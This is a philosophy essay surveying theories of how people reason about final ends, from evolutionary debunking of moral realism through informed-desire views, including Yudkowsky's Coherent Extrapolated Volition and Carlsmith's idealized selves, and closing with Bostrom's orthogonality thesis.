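Street argues that realists can't explain this, because natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. In most cultures people think that they should survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked their young. In her view, selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, and these tendencies influenced, but did not fix, the judgements that people make on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt a strong pull to kill other men's infants.

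A realist has two options for explaining how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. One is to say that they are unrelated. In that case, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck. Reflection wouldn't correct our values, because it tests some of them against others with the same origin.

The other option is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Parfit suggested that our ability to respond to reasons might have helped us survive, as long necks helped giraffes. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival is better. The rival hypothesis is that ancestors who felt that their children's needs called for help tended to look after their children, and so left more descendants. This explains why people value their children, whether or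 not it is true that they should. It also explains widespread tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group. It is also much less obvious how failing to notice an independent truth about value could kill someone than how failing to notice a predator could.

The argument works with any good explanation of our values that leaves out truths about value, whatever the details of evolution. In *The despair of normative realism bot*, Carlsmith imagines a robot whose aim is to follow a ranking of possible worlds in an envelope buried inside Mount Everest. The robot can't reach the envelope, so it uses its own desires as evidence of what the ranking says. Then it learns that whatever produced its desires had no connection with the envelope. This leaves it with no evidence of what the ranking says, and Carlsmith thinks realists face a similar problem.

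Realists often answer that the badness of pain, at least, is obvious. Street replies with a further dilemma. If pain is just a type of sensation, a patient might take a drug that made him enjoy it, and it would be odd to insist that the sensation still gave him a reason to stop it. If pain is by definition a sensation that one is inclined to avoid, then its badness depends on an attitude. But Parfit had already accepted that pain is bad only because people dislike it. He claimed that people have a reason to avoid states they will dislike, even if they don't care about those states now. Street's dilemma about pain doesn't apply to that claim, though her argument about evolution still does.

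### Replies, and what they cost

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection favoured true moral attitudes, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a good answer to Street's dilemma whether or not it is true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Selection led creatures to dislike injuries and to judge that what they dislike is bad. If the claim about pleasure and pain is true, many of those judgements are true, even though nobody's ancestors survived by detecting badness. If it is false, people are wrong about some of the things they are surest of, and realists can accept the sceptical conclusion because it is correct. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about knowledge.

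The first half of this reply explains how selection could have led people to true values by accident, but it assumes that pain is bad, which is the kind of judgement in dispute. Realists can point out that we also rely on our eyes when we explain why eyesight is reliable. But that explanation mentions the predators and cliffs that people see, and so explains why seeing them accurately helped, whereas the explanation of why people think pain is bad never needs to mention its badness. A species of Caligulas could also use Skarsaune's reasoning. They would assume that suffering is good, notice that evolution had led them to seek it, and conclude that they had been lucky enough to evolve true values.

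Another common reply is that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief, since evolution shaped how people weigh evidence too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out this reply, which holds that it is "crazy talk" to make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. Street thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief. But she has also held that constructivism is true from every possible point of view, and *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this is inconsistent with constructivism about reasons for belief.

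Realists therefore can't defend their basic intuitions without using some of them. If they are right about what matters, that is partly because they started with the right intuitions and Caligula, by bad luck, did not. They can say that he is mistaken, but they may have no argument that could show him this.

Street has to accept that a torturer whose values are coherent isn't making a mistake. She can add that hardly anyone is like him, since actual torturers usually care about other things that their cruelty damages, which gives them reasons to stop, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. But if his values are coherent, he has reason to do what he does, and someone who coherently preferred agony on Tuesday would have reason to choose it. Many people will find this harder to believe than any premise in her argument about evolution. Street can reply that natural selection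 would have made them feel that way about agony whether or not realism was true.

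## How people reason about ends without a further end to appeal to

Realists and constructivists disagree about what makes an end worth having, but both expect people to examine their ends by thinking. Thinking about means is easy to describe, because a person starts with an end and looks for a way to achieve it. It is harder to describe how someone thinks about an end when they have no further end to start from. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), suggests that many philosophers believe all practical reasoning is about means mainly because they can't see a clear alternative. Philosophers have described at least four alternatives.

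### Aristotle's remark

People often cite Aristotle on the other side because he says in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor asks how to heal a patient, not whether to. He describes deliberation as working backwards from an end to something the person can do now, and choice as a desire, formed by deliberating, for something in one's own power.

The Greek phrase that translators often render as "means" is literally "the things towards the end", which can include parts of an end, so Aristotle's claim is less like Hume's than it sounds. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that Aristotle thought people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. Wiggins thinks this makes straightforward sense only if choices express different ideas of what a person's end consists in. A self-indulgent man's choices reveal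 his character because they show what he wrongly takes a good life to be.

Schmidtz objects that thinking about the parts of an end isn't thinking about the end, just as someone can consider whether to wear a maroon tie without considering whether to wear a suit. That is true of suits, but "living well" has very little content until a person fills it in, so someone who decides that it includes raising children is thinking about the end itself.

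The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Aristotle agreed with Hume that an end must stay fixed while a person deliberates. She compares deliberation to geometry, where someone who wants a square inside a circle has to construct it by the rules, not just draw something that looks like one. Likewise, someone who pursues wealth has to do it in a way that keeps wealth good for them. Even on this reading, Aristotle's remark covers only deliberation, so he could still have thought that people reason about ends in some other way.

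### Making a vague end definite

Millgram's *Practical Reasoning* (2024) describes specificationism as the view that the important part of practical reasoning is getting a clearer and more definite idea of one's objectives. Aurel Kolnai went further and held in 1962, according to Sylvan, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, if a train leaves at nine and the station is half an hour away, the conclusion that one must leave by half past eight is just a fact about trains and distances.

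Specification starts with an end that is too vague to act on, such as being a good friend. The person proposes a more definite version, such as telling friends the truth even when it hurts. They then ask whether this is a way of being a good friend and whether it fits with their other ends. If it doesn't, they can revise the proposal or one of the other ends. They finish with a definite end that they value as part of friendship.

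Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, applies this method to ends that people value solely for their own sake. He says that specifying an end can be difficult because a person's other ends bear on it and may conflict. He uses Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to explain how people can avoid specifying ends arbitrarily. Wiggins also thought that specifying an end requires a perception of the particular situation that no universal rule could replace. Crifasi (1998) replies in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* that there could still be a single highest end, because circumstances would affect how anyone could achieve it.

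Mara wants to be a good daughter and has always taken this to mean making her father proud. She could instead take it to mean looking after him as he gets old, which fits better with her judgement that she shouldn't arrange her life around his approval. She would then have a reason to stop seeking his approval without giving up on being a good daughter.

A Humean will say that Mara wanted to be a good daughter all along and has only worked out what would satisfy that desire. Williams counted this kind of thinking as deliberation from existing motives. But the original desire doesn't determine what being a good daughter involves. Mara's sister might want to be a good daughter just as much and reasonably decide that it means living nearby, so the desire they share can't explain why they reached different conclusions. The Humean can appeal to their other desires, and if those don't explain the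 difference either, can say that each sister simply chose.

This seems a fair description, but it means that people can reason their way to definite ends they didn't have before. It is less clear whether they can be wrong about those ends. If the self-indulgent man has specified living well in a way that fits everything else he wants, Aristotle would still call him mistaken, but a Humean would not.

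### Ends that people achieve by acquiring other ends

Specification requires that a person already have a vague version of the end. Schmidtz describes how someone could come to value something they didn't already value, even vaguely. In his example, Kate is a surgeon who, as a teenager, had no idea what to do with her life but wanted a career to care about. She settled on surgery, went to medical school and came to value surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage aim a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieved it by giving birth to another end. Finding someone to love is also a maieutic end.

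Kate reasons about means. She wants a career, and she also has ends she never chose, such as being good at what she does. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so a career in music would never make her feel competent. A career that was too easy wouldn't hold her interest for long. If no option stood out, she could still sensibly pick one and hope to grow into it. Once she settles into surgery, she no longer has to look for a career, and she pursues surgery for its own sake.

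A Humean may object that if Kate chose surgery to have a career, then a career is her real end. Schmidtz answers that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. He suggests that he might have nurtured his love of writing because it would help him get a job at a research university, but that it would be odd to infer from this that he won't want to write after he retires.

Kate also wants to have things to live for, and that desire never goes away. A better version of the objection is that her career and even her husband may be means to satisfying it. Schmidtz replies by imagining that her husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, her devotion should end once it stopped serving that purpose, and she should go back to looking for a husband. But she can't simply do that, because she lived for him in particular.

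This reply shows that an end someone acquires for a purpose can become a terminal value, but not that surgery is a better end than any other Kate would have become equally committed to. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se", which a Humean can accept.

Schmidtz also tries to explain how a person could have no ends that are simply given. People start with a biological drive to survive, which gives them a reason to acquire terminal values because the drive weakens if they have nothing to live for. Once they have some, they have a reason to survive in order to pursue them. This circle includes things people want for their own sake, unlike eating only to work and working only to eat. But the grass counter could fit this account too, since counting gives him something to live for and staying alive lets him count more grass.

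Mara may have chosen medicine to please her father but practise it for another reason now. If he died and she kept operating with the same care, that would be some evidence that saving lives had become a terminal value for her.

### Learning from experience what matters

Kate had to guess what she would grow to love, but *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (Millgram, 1993) is about what people learn once they have tried something. In one example, Michelle worked for a company that looked after office plants. She tried to save a tree that had lost almost all its leaves, because a new one would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. She found this so thrilling that she decided her next job would involve caring for living things.

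Pat, a dancer in New York, had the opposite experience. She kept taking waitressing jobs, fighting with the boss and getting fired. She cried all the time and couldn't manage to pay her rent or run errands, but it took her a long time to understand why. Eventually she noticed that other parts of her life were going smoothly. On the first day of yet another job, she quit before taking an order.

Millgram thinks both women reasoned by what he calls practical induction. They began with judgements that particular experiences were desirable or undesirable, generalised to experiences of that kind, and ended up with a new end or a new aversion. Pleasure plays the same role in this reasoning as sight does in reasoning about facts. Someone who opens the fridge and sees milk doesn't infer from anything else that the milk is there. Similarly, Millgram says, to enjoy an activity is to judge directly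 that it is desirable. That judgement can be wrong, as it is for a drug addict, but sight can also be wrong, as it is when a conjuror fools an audience.

A Humean would object that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has found out that trees provide it. Millgram answers by comparing her enjoyment to the feeling of conviction. People who look into a question usually end up more convinced of something, but they are looking for the truth, not for that feeling. Someone who wanted only the feeling could spend time with smooth, sincere-sounding salesmen, but would find them harder to believe because of knowing the reason for listening. In the same way, Michelle treats her enjoyment as a sign that the work is worth doing. If she were interested only in the enjoyment, she wouldn't care about the trees.

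This fits Michelle's own account, since she says that she wants to tend trees, not to get pleasure from tending them. But a feeling of conviction can be a sign of truth because there are facts for the belief to match, so if pleasure is like conviction, Millgram must say what pleasure is a sign of. A value realist can say that it is a sign of what is worth wanting, but Street would ask why anyone should trust pleasure, since natural selection shaped what people enjoy. A Humean can say that pleasure is a sign of what will keep satisfying a person, in which case Michelle has learned something about herself. Caligula, who enjoys making people suffer, could also use practical induction, and he would conclude that he should carry on.

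Mara can't easily tell whether she is elated by a successful operation or by the call to her father afterwards. She could stop calling him for a few months and see whether she still looks forward to operating. She might also notice how much she enjoys teaching junior surgeons, which her father never hears about, and make teaching one of her ends.

### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Some things give little pleasure until a person has spent years on them. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) calls the work of coming to value such things aspiration. She distinguishes it from self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve a value they already have. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she gave up being a vegetarian because she already valued being a good guest, and she knew exactly what she would gain. When she started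 a doctorate in classics, she could see that there was something good about a classicist's life but didn't know exactly what, so she translated thousands of pages and wrote Greek prose in the style of Plato to find out.

An aspirant begins with a grasp of some value that she knows is incomplete. That grasp usually isn't enough to keep her going, so she also needs other motives. A student in a music class may want a good grade, and may promise herself chocolate if she listens to a symphony a bit longer. But she isn't listening just for the grade, because she would reject a way of getting it that didn't help her appreciate music. She listens, asks her teachers what she is missing, and tries again. If this works, she comes to love music for its own sake. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they partly reflect what appeals to her now and partly anticipate what she will care about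 later.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, thinks ordinary reasons can't explain this, because of a dilemma she adapts from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values the student already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, the change seems just to happen to her. Callard answers that the values the student will have later set the standard for what she does now. The student's present desires still cause her to listen, so the future doesn't have to cause the past, but whether she is listening well depends on what a music lover would hear.

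Callard's main evidence is university education. Many students go to university partly to learn what to want, so they are unlike shoppers, who already know what they want. They are also unlike small children, because adults rightly resent having teachers decide what is good for them.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his mind and got him outside. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he found that he liked bending his tired body to his will. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had enough reason to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. He adds that hardly anyone fully understands their own goals. The music student can at least say that people she respects love music and that she wants to know why.

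Katsafanas seems right about what moves people, but the desires he describes don't explain what the student would count as success. If she just wanted to enjoy music, she should be glad to take a pill that made every noise sound wonderful. She would probably refuse, because she wants to hear what is good in the music, and she can't yet say what that is. A Humean can call this a desire for whatever is good in music. That may be accurate, but the desire gives her no way to tell whether she has found it, so she has to depend on her teachers and her own developing judgement.

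*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* makes a different complaint, that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. The criticism is fairer to the music student than to Callard herself, who remembers walking past the stalls of tie-dyed T-shirts in Berkeley and feeling that she carried another world inside her.

A more serious problem is that people can aspire to bad values in the same way. A cult recruit admires the members, treats his doubts as a sign that he hasn't understood, and is eventually certain that he was right to join. Callard assumes in her essay that the changes she discusses are for the better. Without this assumption, an aspirant may be unable to tell whether they are learning to recognize something valuable or being deceived.

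Some of Mara's older colleagues think it matters to sit with patients they can no longer save. Mara only feels restless when she does it, but she suspects they see something she doesn't, so she volunteers at a hospice to try to learn what it is. A Humean might say she wants her colleagues' approval, and would be right if she stopped as soon as they praised her.

### Choices that change what a person values

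Aspirants change slowly and can correct themselves along the way. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines choices that offer less chance of this. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which they could learn only by going through it, and also changes what they most care about. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but they also say that humans can't understand its value, and the bite may have changed what they want. Her main real example is having a first child.

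To compare having a child with not having one, a person needs to give each outcome a utility. Many people try to do this by imagining life as a parent. Paul says this can't work, because nobody knows what it is like to love their own child before they have one. Friends and experts can say what parenthood was like for other people, but not what it will be like for the person deciding.

Some philosophers think people can know enough about a transformative experience to decide rationally whether to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that delights everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that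 someone who relies on this kind of evidence isn't deciding by what the experience will be like for them, or working out its value for themselves. That is true, but it isn't obvious that a rational person has to do so.

The change in values is harder to deal with. Suppose Mara gives a life without children a utility of 6 and a life with a child a utility of 3. If she had a child, she would change and give that life a 9. If she didn't, her values would stay as they are. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people in this position should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If we leave out Mara's past and give her later self a weight of w, then:

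value of having a child = (1 − w) × 3 + w × 9 = 3 + 6w

Suppose having a child is worth 3 to a woman now and 9 later, while not having one is worth 6 at both times. If her later preferences get weight w and her current ones get 1 − w, she should have a child if w is more than 1/2. But her preferences don't determine what w should be. The calculation also assumes that her current and later utilities are on the same scale, although the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Pettigrew suggests a way to match the scales, but philosophers still disagree about whether any such method works. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future self like somebody else, whose wishes have to be balanced against the person's own.

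She proposes that people choose for the sake of discovery, which she calls revelation. Mara can say now whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become, so she would decide on that basis instead of trying to predict whether she would be happier. If she would rather not find out, declining is equally rational. A Humean has no reason to object, because the choice relies on a desire for discovery that Mara either already has or doesn't.

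Callard points out that the desire for discovery is as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child. If Mara could do only one, it wouldn't help her choose, since she can't imagine either life well enough to prefer what she would discover in it. Curiosity also seems a poor reason to become a parent, because it leaves out any concern for the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul might reply that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to anyone who has a child for their own happiness. But that reply wouldn't help Mara choose between having a child and emigrating.

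Callard instead treats the decision as part of a longer process. Most people who have a child have thought about it for years and learned what they can about being a parent, so they have already begun to acquire a parent's values. Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommends taking big decisions in small steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. This is sensible advice when a person can still turn back, but people can't try out having a child before committing to it.

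## What a person would want if fully informed

On the informed-desire view, something is good for a person if they would want it under ideal conditions, such as full information, and it is good for them because they would want it. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like, but on this view, whether it would be good for them depends on whether they would want it if they did know.

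On the informed-desire view, things are good for a person only because that person would want them if fully informed. A value realist might also expect fully informed people to want good things, since they would know which things were good, but wouldn't think that their wanting those things is what makes them good.

The view is attractive mainly because it can explain how people are wrong about their own good without appealing to values independent of them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish to eat it, but would love it if they tried it. Both would want something different if they knew more. This knowledge includes what getting the thing would feel like, as well as facts about it. The nineteenth-century philosopher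 Henry Sidgwick wrote of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it.

### How to idealise a desire

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they bear on the desire, without praise, reward or pressure from anyone. Suppose Mara, the surgeon, wants her father's approval because his temper frightened her as a child. If she repeatedly pictured the mild old man he is now, his approval might come to matter less to her. If it mattered as much as ever, Brandt would call her desire rational because facts and logic could not weaken it, even if the only reason was that it was too ingrained to change.

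In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) separates the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. A fully informed self wouldn't want to learn anything more, though the uninformed person may badly need to. Railton therefore imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete knowledge of their own psychology and circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. We then ask what A+ would want themselves to want if they were to return to A's position.

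In Railton's example, Lonnie is ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear liquids would soon help. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus has this wish. The same facts explain the wish. Railton is a realist in this sense, though he relies on ordinary facts about the person. He accepts that some people's good might include repulsive things. If cruelty turned out to be good for Caligula, Railton would still object that it was immoral.

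In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis counts something as a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he means wanting to want it, so a smoker who hates craving cigarettes wants them but doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when the person imagines having the thing as fully and accurately as possible, which doesn't require knowing every fact. Lewis doesn't assume that everyone would value the same things under these conditions.

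Michael Smith does expect agreement. In his contribution to the same symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he asks how a moral judgement can be a belief and still have a necessary connection with motivation, if motivation requires desire. He answers that the belief is about what one would want if fully rational. He holds that fully rational people would all want the same things for any given situation, whatever they wanted to begin with. If so, reason could settle terminal values for everyone. As evidence that fully rational people would agree, he has cited the agreement that moral argument tends to produce. But people who argue with each other usually share many values already, and it is hard to see what argument would persuade a coherent Caligula.

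*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends the procedure to humanity as a whole and proposes that a very powerful AI should aim at the result. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B.

The full proposal is to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they were predictable enough and agreed with each other, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. People's wishes about the procedure would count too, so the AI would leave out a desire if the person who had it didn't want it to count.

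Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred, so he doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Reaching this conclusion involves removing a motive rather than correcting a belief, as Yudkowsky did in the case of the boxes.

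### Alfred's puppy and seven harder cases

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines a broad version of the view, on which a person's idealised attitudes determine everything that is worth valuing for its own sake, relative to that person. It lists eight people who seem to be making a mistake that idealising would correct:

| Person | Present attitude | What would change it |
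|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learning that Doggo is a robot with no feelings |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learning that her passion comes from wanting to impress a friend |
| Cindy | Wants to raise average welfare | Learning about the theory's strange implications |
| Denny | Would rather buy a grand piano than save several lives | Imagining those lives vividly |
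| Ernesto | Can't bear to cut off his trapped hand, though he will die otherwise | Thinking about it calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Reflecting that she can lose money this way |
| Giovanni | Thinks he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy a suit instead of saving a distant one, and that the cases don't differ | Having to give up one of these beliefs |
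| Harriet | Wants a colleague to suffer | Her own wish not to want this |

Only Alfred makes a plain mistake about means. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking Doggo to the park doesn't achieve that. When he learns this, he stops caring about Doggo's happiness, but the terminal value behind his concern hasn't changed. Lonnie is in the same position, since he drinks milk to feel better.

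In the other cases, idealising changes what people want for its own sake or determines which of their conflicting attitudes should take priority. Denny already knows how many lives the money would save. Betty rejects her passion because of where it came from, but someone else could learn the same fact and still care about the cause. Francene, like Maurice, could break her circle at any of three places. Ernesto's case looks most like Alfred's, because cutting off his hand is a means to staying alive. But he also wants to keep the hand, and he can't work out from the facts alone which desire matters more.

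Carlsmith suspects that the informed-desire view seems more plausible than it should because people have cases like Alfred's in mind. He adds that a Humean should never have expected full information to do much more. If what we know now can't settle what to want for its own sake, it isn't clear why knowing everything would. This seems right about justification, though information can still cause people's terminal values to change, as it might for Betty.

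### Can one person appreciate every life?

To compare two lives fairly, an informed person would have to know what each is like for the person living it. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could do this for every life open to them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts this with choosing between ice creams. Someone can try licorice and then peach without acquiring different tastes. Someone deciding whether to become sensitive to other people's feelings or to ignore them with "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer either one.

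David Sobel raised similar doubts in 1994. Someone who has kissed many people can't experience another kiss as if it were their first. A person might try living one life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But whoever remembered everything might go mad, or be too unlike the people who had lived each life to judge it well. Having known far better lives, they might also think their ordinary self would be better off dead, as people sometimes imagine they would be after a serious brain injury. That would be a poor reason to think the ordinary life wasn't worth living.

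Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that a fully informed adviser is impossible, and suggests a weaker standard in which "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Mara can learn a lot about teaching and hospice work before choosing between them, even if she can't know every life she might have led.

Another response to the objection is to use several advisers. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) considers a parliament of versions of the same person who have developed in different ways, and who vote and make trades. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs to forget anything. But no member can compare their own life with all the others either, and someone has to choose the members and the voting rules. The essay argues that these problems might not matter for Yudkowsky's proposal, which is a way of finding out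 roughly what people value, not a definition that has to be right in every case. The objection therefore seems to defeat the claim that a person's good is a complete ranking made by one all-knowing self, but not the use of better-informed selves as evidence.

Rosati also argued that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. If a blunt woman lists her friends' faults, her adviser would need empathy to understand how they feel. But the adviser's wishes may not move her if she lacks empathy herself. In Norlin's comparison, a person who hates chocolate needn't order it just because some imaginary self is obsessed with it.

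Rosati thinks the view has trouble with questions about what kind of person to be, because it identifies people with their current motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives can include their ideals. This helps if the blunt woman wishes she were kinder. If she doesn't, the defender must say that the adviser's empathy counts even though nothing she cares about supports it, which makes the view much less Humean.

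### Different routes to the same facts

Even if a person could learn everything, they might end up with different values depending on what they learned first. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who likes crypto and the Stoics and is about to start medical training in Delaware. They move there with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If they had met somebody else first, they might have read the same books later and been unmoved. The same could happen to idealised people, so there may be no single answer to what a person would want if fully informed.

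Railton noticed this problem. We can often predict how one new belief would change someone's desires, so he suggests that we could reach A+ through a long series of small changes. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a "big 'if'". He also points out that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so a person's beliefs, taken together, might largely determine their desires. But this is weak evidence, because people's desires also influence what they choose to learn, and similar upbringings could produce both similar beliefs and similar desires.

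The view can handle some disagreement between routes. Almost no version of Mara that she would recognise as better informed would devote its life to eating bricks, so she can rule that out without knowing which version is ideal. Yudkowsky's proposal also allows for disagreement, since his AI is supposed to wait or shut down rather than guess when someone's idealised wishes are too unpredictable, which he calls "spread". But if half the plausible versions of Mara would keep operating and half would leave medicine, the view doesn't determine which is better for her.

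### What makes a procedure ideal?

A blow to the head could make Mara want to eat bricks, but it wouldn't make eating them good for her. Defenders of the informed-desire view therefore have to explain why some ways of changing a person's desires count and others don't. *Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) argues that they can't. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, checking would be pointless. Realists can similarly say that informed people are better at recognising what is good. But on the informed-desire view, there is no independent answer for them to recognise.

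Defenders could say that informed desires give more believable results than actual desires do. Enoch thinks this defense isn't enough, because it looks like adjusting a theory until it gives the answers one already wanted.

Sobel replies that informed people do have something to get right, namely what each option would be like. People comparing ice creams might clean their palates and try the flavours in different orders. This helps them learn what each flavour is like, without assuming that one is their favourite independently of what they prefer. Sobel argues that when someone wants a thing because they misunderstand it, they don't want the thing as it really is. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

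Sobel's reply seems good but incomplete. It explains why we should tell Alfred about Doggo and why Denny should imagine the lives he could save. But suppose Ernesto knows exactly what cutting off his hand would be like, and still wants different things when he is frightened and when he is calm. An accurate forecast doesn't explain why the calm desire should count for more, or why Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite should override the spite.

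Defenders could let people decide what counts as ideal. Harriet's spite would then not count, because she would rather be without it. But Carlsmith points out that people can be as divided about who they want to be as about anything else. He also asks why desires about desires should outrank other desires. If someone's favourite method of reflection would make them stop caring about their family, they might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

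We can't settle which method to use by asking which one the person would choose if idealised, because we would already need to know how to idealise them. That would be like telling people who disagree about voting rules to settle it with the best voting rule. Nor is it enough that the person would approve of the method afterwards, because thoroughly brainwashed people may approve of their brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. If ten copies of a person thought about their values for a thousand years, we could still ask whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake.

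### Insight and manipulation

Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or bad logic. The altruist could see it as brainwashing, but after reading it, they would think it had shown them a better way to live. Someone who cares about more than pleasure might likewise learn that spending time in a bliss-inducing machine would convince them that nothing else mattered as much. They would have learned exactly what the machine was like, so we can't tell from an accurate forecast of their change whether they had discovered something or become addicted.

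We could distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. If a gifted speaker could persuade people of anything, they should be wary of what he persuades them of. But Carlsmith notes that people come to love their home towns in much the same way, since most would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The rule also doesn't exclude the novel, which might work only because of its content, and neither does Brandt's ban on praise and pressure.

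A realist could say that the novel gives insight if egoism is correct and misleads people if it isn't. An informed-desire theorist can't say this. They could judge the novel by the altruist's values before reading it, but then someone with bad values could dismiss every good argument against those values as manipulation. If they judge it by the altruist's values after reading it, any sufficiently thorough manipulation counts as insight.

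### Galaxy Joe

Full information might also require a mind very different from a human one. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny, mirror-like machines that are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake.

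If the process that produced galaxy Joe was ideal, the informed-desire view implies that he is right. But ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become an alien. Carlsmith points out that we could also imagine enhancing a dog into such a being. It would be strange to let that being decide whether to put the original dog down, and it isn't obvious why humans are different.

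Yudkowsky took precautions against this. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an idealised wish to the person as they are now, and thinks distant selves should find it easier to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this might be no reason for people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a reason to stop them destroying the cheesecake they have. This is sensible, but it means present people decide how far to trust their ideal selves.

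Carlsmith concludes that people always have to decide for themselves whether to defer to an idealised self. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, along with whatever in him would have produced it. Even if the friend would become cruel under certain conditions, he would still have to choose how to respond to that fact. On this view, people can treat imagined selves as advisers and trust some of them a great deal, but treating the judgement of one of them as final is itself a choice.

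This gives up much of what made the informed-desire view attractive, since that view was supposed to explain how people could be wrong about their terminal values. Carlsmith still allows for mistakes about means, and he thinks that people can have good reason to defer to their idealised selves when those selves agree. But if Mara's better-informed selves disagreed about whether she should stay in medicine, she would have to choose between them, and no further standard would make her choice correct or mistaken. Carlsmith hopes that such a choice needn't be arbitrary, but admits that he hasn't worked out how.

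## Whether greater intelligence changes final goals

According to the informed-desire view, people might want different things if they knew more and thought better. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that thinking better needn't change an agent's terminal values, which he calls final goals: the things it wants for their own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be far better than any human at all of these and care only about calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible.

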